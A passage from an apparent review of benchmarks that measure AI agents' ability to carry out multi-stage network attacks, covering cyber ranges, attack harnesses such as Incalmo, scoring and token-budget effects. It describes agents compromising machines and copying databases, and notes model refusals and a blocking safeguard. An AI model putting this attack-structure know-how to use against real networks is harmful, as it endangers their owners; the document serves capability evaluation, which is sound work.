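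RangeBench uses similar levels of information, and the added information makes a larger difference. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of attacks when given only the entry address and objective, 20.1% with a map, and 55.7% when it also received the services, their known flaws and any necessary logins.

In both benchmarks, Level 2 adds several kinds of help at once, so the comparison cannot show which ones mattered. Jiang and colleagues also point out that naming a public flaw may lead a model to recall training data about it. If so, part of the gain comes from recall, and the gain would be smaller for a flaw that nobody has written about. Neither benchmark has a level that gives the agent the weaknesses but no map, and a map may help more when the agent has already been told what to attack.

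### Attack trees and CyScenarioBench

Each attack path in RangeBench runs through three machines in sequence, with no branches. Real intruders usually have several options, some of which lead nowhere. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench around attack trees, whose branches represent these options. If the goal is to read a payroll file, one branch might require a payroll clerk's account and another an administrator's, and each would divide further into ways of getting that account. At each point in the tree, Irregular records what the attacker must be able to do and what must be true of the network.

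Irregular starts from real incidents, extracts the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced, and turns these into a tree. It then builds a new environment around the tree, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering the incident. The benchmark tests models at three levels:

- A **task** covers a single skill, such as writing a piece of code. It requires no planning across steps.
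- A **path** follows one branch of the tree through several steps, so the model has to plan and keep track of what it has learned.
- A **campaign** is the whole attack, with several possible routes and incomplete information. The model has to choose a route and recover if it fails.

A model that passes the tasks but fails the path made from them probably has trouble connecting steps. If it completes paths but fails the campaign, it more likely has trouble choosing between routes or abandoning a bad one. CyScenarioBench's levels vary how much of the attack the agent has to manage, whereas AgentCyberRange's levels vary what the agent knows.

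The environments also contain simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out login details from meeting recordings. Irregular acknowledges that its measure of how errors build up over a long attack is still coarse.

### Planted and unplanned paths

Planting an attack path gives the evaluator a known solution to measure progress against, but the evaluator has to confirm that the path works. Jiang and colleagues' system joined known vulnerable services into 1,840 candidate networks and then had an AI agent attempt each attack with instructions. The agent succeeded in 1,148. In a separate sample of 200 candidates, the machines and services ran properly in 190, but the agent completed the attack in only 120. Checking only that the machines and services ran properly would have accepted 70 networks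 with no attack known to work.

As a side effect, this filter limits RangeBench to networks that an AI agent could complete with help. A stronger model retried 150 of the rejected networks and completed 12, so some of them were difficult but not impossible.

A network with one working attack path may also have others, because real software contains weaknesses that the people who install it do not know about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may miss valid alternative routes. In a related test on web applications, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that the designers had not planted.

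Training networks for human penetration testers usually have many attack paths. Happe and Cito's earlier test used a network called GOAD, which has dozens of possible paths and no authoritative list of them. They could count the accounts the agent compromised, but could not say what share of the possible attacks it had found. Agents may also take the same easy route through such networks every time, leaving the harder routes untested.

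The CIDeX network was built to train human defenders. Its four compartments are an internet-facing zone, an internal network, ordinary users' computers and administrators' computers. Experts took up to 30 person-months to prepare two attacks for the three-day exercise, and Tung and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could prepare such attacks faster.

The first trials used two existing agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, with three runs each. Cochise, the agent from Happe and Cito's earlier test, mapped the network but never broke in. OpenHands, a general coding agent, got in every time but kept losing its connection and never reached a second machine. In Happe and Cito's test, Cochise had started inside the network and compromised accounts. The two tests used different models and networks, but they suggest that how capable an agent looks can depend on its starting access.

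Tung and colleagues then built AEGIS, which has full access to the network. It inspects every machine and tests possible weaknesses one at a time before searching for a sequence that reaches the goal. It produced working attacks within days. The team concludes that inside information currently gives a substantial advantage. But AEGIS also had different software and a different model, so this comparison isolates the value of information less cleanly than AgentCyberRange's levels do.

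In the exercise, defenders rated AEGIS's attacks about as highly as the experts' for learning, engagement, believability and challenge, although AEGIS compromised only 3 or 4 machines per scenario and the experts compromised 11 and 28. A range can therefore convince its defenders without a very elaborate attack. AEGIS also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers had not intended. An agent tested on that network could have made progress by exploiting these mistakes.

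### Public or private

Anyone can run MHBench or AgentCyberRange, check the results and test a new model under the same conditions. But a model's developer may include them in its training data, deliberately or not. Singer and colleagues expect this to happen to MHBench and propose keeping some future tests private. Irregular keeps all of CyScenarioBench private, which protects it from memorisation but leaves outsiders unable to judge how difficult or realistic it is. UK AISI's The Last Ones is not open either.

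Generating new networks only partly addresses memorisation. A model cannot have memorised a layout that did not exist when it was trained, but it may know the planted flaws well because most of them are public. Public access to a network does not guarantee that a test can be repeated. Happe and Cito note that commercial training platforms may change the software on their machines and usually do not publish instructions for rebuilding them.

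### Realism and repeatability

Generated networks are easy to produce in large numbers, and Jiang and colleagues could vary the background machines while leaving the attack unchanged. Ghanem argues that generated networks are less coherent. In a real company, a document in one department may reveal how another department's systems are organised. A program that combines weaknesses from a list is unlikely to produce such a clue, so a person has to design the network as a whole. Few people can do this well, and most of them are busy defending real networks.

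Simulated employees and active defenders, like the AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), also make a network more realistic, but they make runs harder to compare. They may respond differently each time, so an agent's score depends partly on luck. Evaluators can compensate by repeating runs, but a large exercise with human defenders is too expensive to repeat often.

Resetting the network is also unrealistic because, as Hicks and colleagues note, real networks keep running and changing. They add that training in short episodes biases agents towards quick wins. Some real intruders wait months or years between gaining access and acting. AgentCyberRange allows two hours per attempt, so it cannot test whether an agent could stay hidden that long.

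## The software around the model

When an agent stalls in a simulated network, the cause may be the model or the harness, the software that determines what the model reads at each step, which tools it can use, what happens after an error and when the run ends. Evaluators can therefore raise or lower a score by changing only the harness.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Papers often present a difference of 2 to 4 points between models as a meaningful advance.

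Hacking tests show the same effect. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran GPT-5 in three general coding agents on 104 small web applications, each with a hidden flag. With the same spending limit and scoring, Codex solved 70 in its first pass, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. Part of the gap reflects effort, since Pi and OpenCode stopped exploring sooner on many of the tasks they failed. As a result, Codex cost more than twice as much per pass.

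### The parts of a harness

The simplest harness puts one model in a loop with a command line. More elaborate ones divide the work among several parts:

- The **planner** keeps track of the overall goal and chooses the next task, such as finding the accounts on a machine.
- The **executor** turns the task into specific actions and responds to their results.
- The **checker** tests whether an action really worked before the agent relies on it.
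- The **memory** stores findings such as machines and passwords, so that the agent can look them up later.
- The **tool interface** determines which actions the model can request and how it sees the results.

Each part can be a language model, an ordinary program or a mixture of the two, and this choice affects what a score measures. If an ordinary program breaks into the machines, a successful run doesn't show that the model could have done so.

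In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a newer version of the agent from their earlier test. It uses a language model as both planner and executor. Each task gets a fresh executor, which the harness discards after it returns a summary. This keeps the output of one task from crowding out everything else, but any details missing from the summary never reach the planner.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes the problems with leaving all the important work to either the harness or the model. If the harness does it, good and bad models get much the same score. If the model has to do everything, a weak one may fail, and the score alone doesn't show whether it made a bad decision or botched a mechanical step, such as writing out its results in full.

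### Incalmo

The team at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that built MHBench also ran the main experiment on harnesses for network attacks. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first tested their harness, Incalmo, on ten networks. They later expanded the experiment to 40.

Incalmo uses the language model only as the planner. The model chooses among five tasks inspired by ATT&CK and the kill chain: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions, searching a machine for information and exfiltrating data. Ordinary programs carry out these tasks. When the model chooses to move to a particular machine, for example, a program looks for a known weakness there and uses a ready-made exploit from a library. Incalmo also keeps its findings in a database, which the model can query,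 and uses them to calculate possible attack paths.

In one run on the Equifax network, Claude Sonnet 4 first chose the web server that offers no route further into the network. It then chose the other one, had it searched, and used the logins found there to reach the databases. Incalmo's programs carried out the break-ins based on the model's choices.

The systems used for comparison mostly had the model write its own commands. The two versions of the experiment compare as follows:

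| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10 | 40 |
| Models used with Incalmo | Nine, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Runs | Five per model and network, up to 75 minutes each | Five per network, up to 75 minutes each |
| Networks where Incalmo reached at least one goal | 9 | 37 |
| Networks where Incalmo reached every goal | 5 | 9 |
| Networks where the other systems reached at least one goal | 1 | 3 |

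The gap between 37 and 3 is far too large to be due to chance, but the 37 is a generous count because a network counted as a success if the agent obtained one critical asset in any of its five runs. The figure therefore reflects what an attacker could get in five attempts on networks without active defences. Complete success was much rarer, partly because models often stopped after reaching one goal, even when Incalmo could have shown them further paths.

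The share of networks with complete success fell from half in the first version to less than a quarter in the second. The drop doesn't show that Incalmo got worse, because the first version counted a network if any of its models succeeded. Complete success was also unreliable in the first version. Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded completely in all five runs on a network inspired by the Colonial Pipeline attack, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in four of five on the Equifax network, but no other pairing of model and network did as well. All the models failed on one network, where they had to scan again from inside after breaking in.

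In the first version, models using Incalmo took over all 15 target machines in the Colonial Pipeline network in 12 to 18 minutes and copied all 48 Equifax databases in as little as 54 minutes. The most expensive run cost about $15.

### How much the model contributed

Singer and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. In one variant, the models had to choose from 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or using a particular exploit, instead of the five high-level tasks. None of the nine models reached a goal in any of the ten networks. Incalmo's own programs used much the same actions, so the models had working exploits available but couldn't combine them into an attack.

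In a second variant, the models kept the five tasks but could no longer query the database or the possible attack paths. They still succeeded in some networks, but in one to five fewer. So some of the planning that seems to come from the model also depends on Incalmo.

For the third test, the team replaced the ordinary programs with executors that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was also the planner. The agent failed completely on all three networks when every program was replaced, but partly succeeded on all three when only the lateral movement program was replaced. The model could apparently handle some tasks well enough separately, but not a whole attack made of them. The executors might have done better with more than ten interactions per task, a limit the team set because these runs cost up to $30 each.

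Small models with Incalmo also outperformed larger models without it. In a network of 25 machines that each hold a login for another, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 without Incalmo copied one. Singer and colleagues conclude that Incalmo mattered more than model size.

That conclusion depends on the library containing the right exploits. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the research that the team built some of the tools for these scenarios, and that attacks on real networks would need new ones. If a machine has a weakness that the library doesn't cover, the attack on it fails however good the plan is. The 37 successes are therefore good evidence that a model can direct an attack when reliable tools do the technical work, but poor evidence that it could do that work itself.

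### Whether later models need the help

Anthropic repeated the Equifax test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only a command line and standard security tools. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the target network under these conditions. It searched its own machine, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs. It recognised the vulnerable software immediately and wrote a working exploit from memory.

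*AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that models can now attack networks of dozens of machines without the custom tools that earlier generations needed. The results support this for only some networks, since Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine it was given. The Equifax flaw has also been public since 2017, and a model that remembers a famous flaw can exploit it without an exploit library but may still need one for an obscure flaw. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic saw "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks.

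More recent models need less help from the software around them. UK AISI saw Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks autonomously. Happe and Cito used a harness of just 630 lines of code, with which Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three domains of the GOAD network in three of five runs. Gemini cost about a twelfth as much per hour as Claude but compromised fewer accounts per hour.

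In pilot runs, an even simpler harness, made for programming and without long-term planning, got through the first break-in but no further. Happe and Cito tried it with only one model, so this doesn't show that simple harnesses fail in general. They expect the need for such software to shrink as models improve, but think smaller models will still benefit from it.

Programming tests show a similar trend. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range may be narrower partly because the tasks had become too easy to separate good harnesses from bad ones. On SWE-bench Pro, where scores are lower, Opus 4.5 still gained almost 10 points from a change of harness. Strong models may therefore need little help from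 the harness on familiar networks but still benefit from it on difficult ones.

### Adding one function at a time

Incalmo changes several things at once. Huang and colleagues, whose subtasks on practice machines appeared earlier, instead added five functions separately to three existing agents. The table shows the share of subtasks each agent completed and how many percentage points each function added:

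| Agent | Unmodified | Shared memory | Messages between parts | Checks before using a tool | Adaptive planning | Real-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

Two of the agents gained most from adaptive planning, which lets an agent revise its plan after a failure, while PentestGPT gained more from passing messages between its parts. PenHeal, which was already better at keeping track of earlier results, gained the least from shared memory. A function's value thus depends on what the harness lacks. Real-time monitoring had a narrower effect. It let the agents complete tasks that involved intercepting traffic, which they had all failed before.

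The study also gives each agent a "maximum" of 100%. For all three, this equals the unmodified score plus the five gains, so it appears to be a sum rather than the result of a run. Adding the gains is hard to justify because the functions overlap. For instance, memory and messages between parts can both stop an agent from repeating a scan, so an agent that has one will gain less from the other.

GPT-4 without any of this software completed 72.7% of subtasks, slightly more than the best agent with one added function (72.4%). Dividing an agent into more parts can evidently create problems that the added functions then have to fix. People also intervened in many of the runs, so none of these scores measures how the software performs without human help.

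### Matching conditions and drawing out ability

Evaluators comparing models try to keep everything else the same. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six models in a harness with default settings and counted any attempt that reached $3 as a failure. A dollar limit gives every model the same amount of money, but that money buys more text from a cheap model than from an expensive one. Larger token budgets can raise scores considerably, so a comparison should state the limit and its unit.

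Prompts need the same care, because advice that sounds helpful can make an agent solve fewer tasks. Dhakal and colleagues tested Codex with two sets of security instructions. With its default prompt, Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes. It solved 64 and 58 with the first set of instructions, and 60 and 68 with the second. Both sets also raised the cost.

Dhakal and colleagues also compared plain Codex with the published results of two specialised hacking harnesses. MAPTA was 9.6 points ahead when both used GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2 was 5.2 points ahead when both used GPT-5.2. These leads are uncertain, since the researchers did not run the specialised systems themselves and the budgets differed. Two passes of plain Codex with GPT-5 together solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA's published result. Switching Codex to GPT-5.5 raised its average from 67.3% to 92.3%, a larger gain than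 either specialised harness's lead. The newer model had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each.

A shared harness is less suitable for measuring the most a model can do. Codex, for example, comes from OpenAI and may work better with OpenAI's models than with others. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to give each model a harness that suits it, or the test may miss some of the model's abilities, a failure called under-elicitation.

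On the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding a single target when it used a command line, but it copied all 48 databases when it used Incalmo. An evaluator who had tried only the command line would have missed that the model could direct such an attack. Refusals can also hide ability. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's "o" models because a safeguard blocked the models from carrying out attacks.

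Attackers can also build good harnesses and keep improving them after a model's release. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* cites GTG-1002, a real campaign in which attackers used an AI model with various tools, as consistent with the view that models give useful help when they have suitable software and human assistance. A model's failure in a poor harness is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in a better one.

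Too much help from the software overstates the model's ability, because the score then includes what the tools can do. Testing the same model with a plain harness and a specialised one shows how much the specialised software adds. Dhakal and colleagues recommend that studies of new harnesses always publish the same model's result with a plain harness, along with its settings, costs and the variation between repeated runs.

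## How a multi-stage run is scored

A run in a cyber range can last hours and include hundreds of actions, and the evaluator has to reduce it to a few numbers. All 16 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed reported whether the agent completed each task, but only six tracked intermediate steps and only eight recorded token counts. Different measures of the same runs can give quite different impressions.

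### How far the attack got

Full completion is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the final goal. This is easy to interpret, but a run that fails at the last step counts the same as one that never finds a second machine. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step network, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10, according to the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

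Counting steps or milestones gives credit for partial progress. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Kimi K3 reached step 17. These averages include both finished and unfinished runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine unfinished runs averaged about 15. Much of the gap therefore comes from how often each model finished.

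Steps also differ in difficulty. TechInformed notes that the later steps in The Last Ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so five steps near the end represent more progress than five near the start. The step at which an agent stalls doesn't show why it stalled. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model may lack the skill for that step or be unable to keep a long plan going.

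Happe and Cito object more fundamentally that a list of milestones treats an attack as a single sequence of steps. Real attackers pursue several routes at once, and an agent that finds one not on the list may get little credit. Lists that name particular tools are also a problem, because an agent may use a newer version with a different name. Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, has an optional mode that tracks progress by asking the agent a question about each step, such as which files contain login details. But the questions also reveal what to look for, which changes the performance being measured.

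Counting compromised hosts doesn't require a fixed order. AgentCyberRange, the set of eight networks built by Liu and colleagues, uses this measure. The count gives a minor server the same weight as the machine that gives access to the rest of the network. The instructions told agents that reaching many machines usually scores better than gaining full control of one, so the scoring rule probably influenced how they attacked.

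None of the three measures lowers an agent's score for activity that defenders could detect. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alerts, and agents in AgentCyberRange repeatedly triggered honeypots without losing points.

### Time, money and tokens

The human time equivalent is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take one about 20 hours. For its collection of smaller hacking tasks, UK AISI combines such figures into a time horizon, the length of task at which a model's estimated success rate falls to a chosen level. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself could take more or less time.

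The human times are fairly rough because UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. Its time horizon therefore depends heavily on how the fitted curve continues past the longest tasks.

Elapsed time depends partly on how fast the provider's computers run the model. It also varies between runs, so a median and a record can differ greatly. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives one figure, while Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the model's median run as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429, although both models solved the range in every completed run.

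Runs that use the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run in one of UK AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so Opus cost about 70 times as much as DeepSeek. Happe and Cito favour reporting costs because models divide text into tokens differently and have different prices for input and output tokens. But prices change often, so a study that reports both token counts and costs will remain easier to interpret.

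### Checking that a machine was really compromised

An agent may report a success it didn't have, for instance because it misread a tool's output. Evaluators therefore look for evidence on the target machine. In AgentCyberRange, the agent's instructions are to leave a marker file on each machine it takes over. A separate verifier program periodically checks the machines and counts those with the right file in the right place. To earn credit when the task requires administrator control, the agent must put the file in a folder that only an administrator can write to.

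The related test on web applications has a stricter check. The verifier confirms that the attack had a real effect, such as retrieving a random string from the database. It also compares the address that the agent attacked with the one in the reference solution. Otherwise the agent could get credit for exploiting the wrong flaw in an application that has two similar ones.

Liu and colleagues chose these rules to avoid false successes, but an agent that takes over a machine and forgets the marker gets nothing.

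Researchers must decide which runs to include in the total, because the verifier cannot determine this. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, and Liu and colleagues left these out of the model's success rates. This is reasonable for estimating what the model can do when it does not refuse, but refusals should count as failures in an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed with the public version.

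### One attempt, the average or any of three

Evaluators usually run an agent several times and then have to combine the results. Suppose there are N targets and k attempts, and the agent succeeds c times on a given target. Three measures are common:

- **Single-attempt success** is the share of the N targets that the agent compromised in one particular attempt.
- **Average success** is the sum of all the c values divided by N × k.
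- **Any-of-k success** is the share of targets for which c is at least 1.

"Pass@k" usually means the third measure. Liu and colleagues use "Pass@3 (Avg.)" for the second and "Pass@3 (Max)" for the third, so a bare "pass@3" can be ambiguous. These are their results when the agents received only the addresses of the entry points:

| Model | Single attempt | Average of three | Any of three | Tokens per run | Minutes per run |
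|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 37.4 million | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 40.0 million | 92 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 21.8 million | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 20.0 million | 81 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% | 17.8 million | 111 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 18.2 million | 104 |

GPT-5.5 leads on every measure, but the order of the models below it depends on the measure. Qwen is second on a single attempt, and Opus is second on the average. Kimi ties with Opus on a single attempt, although Kimi's average is less than half of Opus's.

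The percentages for GPT-5.5 are consistent with a total of 41 targets. If that is the total, the model compromised 13 of the 41 (31.7%) with one attempt per target. With three attempts per target, it succeeded in 39 of 123 attempts (also 31.7%) and compromised 18 different targets (43.9%).

If every target had been equally hard and the attempts independent, three attempts would have compromised about 68% of them at least once (1 − 0.683³). The actual figure was 44% because GPT-5.5 succeeded repeatedly on some targets and never on 23 of the 41. On the 18 that it compromised at least once, it succeeded in 39 of 54 attempts, or 72%. This rate is somewhat inflated because it includes only targets with at least one success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use a stricter test to separate which tasks a model can solve from how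 reliably it solves them. They count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, and then measure its reliability on those tasks.

When a run covers a whole network, any-of-three success can also count more machines than any single run compromised. If one run compromises machines A and B and another compromises A and C, the measure counts all three. GPT-5.5's 18 targets are therefore the ones it compromised in at least one run. Its average of 13 per attempt is a better guide to a single intrusion.

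Results could vary considerably between runs. GPT-5.5 failed against one service when it relied on a ready-made exploit, then succeeded in another run by writing its own. In the web application test, it found 31 of 110 flaws across three runs, 14 of them in only one run.

The appropriate measure depends on the attacker. Any-of-k success is relevant for an attacker who can try again without being noticed. If the first failure would alert the defenders, single-attempt success is more relevant, and the average over k attempts estimates it with less noise than one attempt does.

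When there are more than k runs, an evaluator can use all of them to estimate any-of-k success. With c successes in n runs, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the estimated chance that three attempts would include a success is 1 − 84/120, or 30%. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which raises the estimate to 97%.

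### How errors compound

An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps would finish only about 19% of runs, because the chances multiply. Three features of real attacks change this result.

If the agent can try each step twice and the tries are independent, its chance per step rises to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and its chance of finishing rises to 92%. But a second try helps only if the agent notices that the first failed, and if the failure didn't crash the service or lock the account. It also helps little if the agent repeats the same mistake.

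**Alternative paths.** Two separate 32-step routes, each with a 19% chance of success, give a 35% chance that at least one works. If the routes share their first 16 steps, the chance falls to 30%, because a failure in the shared part blocks both.

**Dependence between steps.** An agent might understand the network in half of its runs, with 99% success per step, and misunderstand it in the other half, with 91%. Its average success on the first step would be 95%, but it would finish about 39% of runs, twice what the simple formula gives, because its failures are concentrated in the runs where it misunderstands the network. Dependence can also lower the completion rate. An agent may pass a step in a separate test, where it gets everything it needs, but fail the same step in a network because it overlooked a password two hours earlier.

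The product is still correct if each figure is the chance of success at that step given everything that came before. Isolated tasks do not measure those chances, so multiplying their scores gives an unreliable forecast for a whole network.

If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, as the simple version assumes, a 10% completion rate would imply about 93% success per step, and an average run would get through 12 steps. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. Ten runs are too few to say much, but one would expect a higher average if the later steps are harder.

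### What a few runs can establish

Each run in a large range takes hours, and few teams run many. In Happe and Cito's review, the number of runs per model was between one and six. UK AISI normally ran ten attempts at The Last Ones. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty such small numbers leave. These are exact two-sided 95% intervals, assuming independent runs with the same chance of success:

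| Observed result | Range for the underlying success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The last row applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved UK AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs. The lower limit is the success rate p at which 12 successes in a row would have only a 2.5% chance. Solving p^12 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.74. The runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds in this network, but they don't rule out one failure in every four or five attempts. To raise the lower limit to 95%, an evaluator would need 72 successes in a row, which would cost about $12,000 at $168 per run. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) refers to "every completed run", so the interval leaves out any run that broke down before finishing.

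The interval covers only repeated runs of the same test. A second network might have a weakness that the model handles badly, and another hundred runs on the first network would not reveal this.

Small samples make it even harder to compare models. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 37% of the time. Concluding that the later version is better therefore requires other evidence too, such as its success on a second range that the earlier one could not complete.

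### Why a score needs its budget

A failed run may only show that the agent ran out of tokens. To test how often this happens, UK AISI and Irregular gave models unusually large budgets on their private hacking tasks, with results reported in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (cycles of the agent's loop). Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

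The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would report that the model almost always fails.

The study's samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and UK AISI could not fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. The pattern may also be weaker outside hacking. The runs were fairly cheap, at about $10 on average for UK AISI and at most $60, but repeating them across many tasks is expensive.

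A low token limit affects long tasks most. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On smaller tasks, the estimated 80% time horizon for the best current models was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is approximate because the longest task UK AISI listed for this collection takes 12 hours. The apparent trend of progress over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

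The score also depends on how an evaluator divides the token budget. An any-of-ten score with 10 million tokens per attempt uses as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million. On The Last Ones, all ten short attempts would have failed, while Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 long ones. Short attempts can work better on other tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten short attempts on a test of academic questions, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%.

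They recommend reporting a curve instead of a single score. For each run, the evaluator records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at any token budget is the share of runs that succeeded within it. One set of long runs therefore provides results for every smaller budget, as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under a lower limit. That may not hold when the instructions mention the limit, as they did in AgentCyberRange.

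If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower bound. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The number of runs should also stay the same along the curve. UK AISI's early chart for The Last Ones averaged 15 runs of some models up to 10 million tokens but 5 beyond that, so a bend at that point could come from the change in sample.

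Irregular proposes using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to judge how large a budget is worthwhile. If ten attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $25. The figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. It is undefined when no attempt succeeds. Opus 4.6, for example, reached the end of The Last Ones in none of its ten runs, which would cost about $850 in total at list prices.

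Limits set in steps or hours are hard to convert into tokens. AgentCyberRange allowed 500 steps and two hours per attempt. Under these limits, GPT-5.5 used twice as many tokens as GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 of the 120 minutes, so a slow connection may have prevented some successes. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. This 30% is not directly comparable to its 31.7% in AgentCyberRange, because the first is the share of attempts that completed the whole attack, the second is the share of machines compromised, and nobody has matched the limits.

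## Where agents succeed and fail along the attack

A completion rate for a whole network doesn't show which stages of the attack the agent handled well. Researchers have tested the early stages individually more often than the late ones. In the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), 17% of papers deal with reconnaissance and 14% with initial access, but only 3% with privilege escalation and 2% each with lateral movement and exfiltration. Another 14% test complete attacks, which may include the late stages.

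### The stages that cost attackers most

Google DeepMind's framework for testing AI hacking ability starts from how much time, money and expertise each stage of an attack takes a human. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce these requirements for stages where they used to be high. If a specialist needs months to find an unknown software flaw, an AI that does most of that work makes the whole attack much cheaper, while an AI equally good at a stage that takes an afternoon saves little.

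To find the most expensive stages, the team asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what a colleague of median skill would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, and to divide their estimates among the phases of the kill chain. On average, Weaponization accounted for 36% of the estimated cost and Reconnaissance for 19%. Actions on objectives accounted for 18%, or 11% without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Command and control accounted for 6% and Installation for 3%.

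The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, with at most 30 commands for each, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, so one more success would have doubled either of the two lowest rates.

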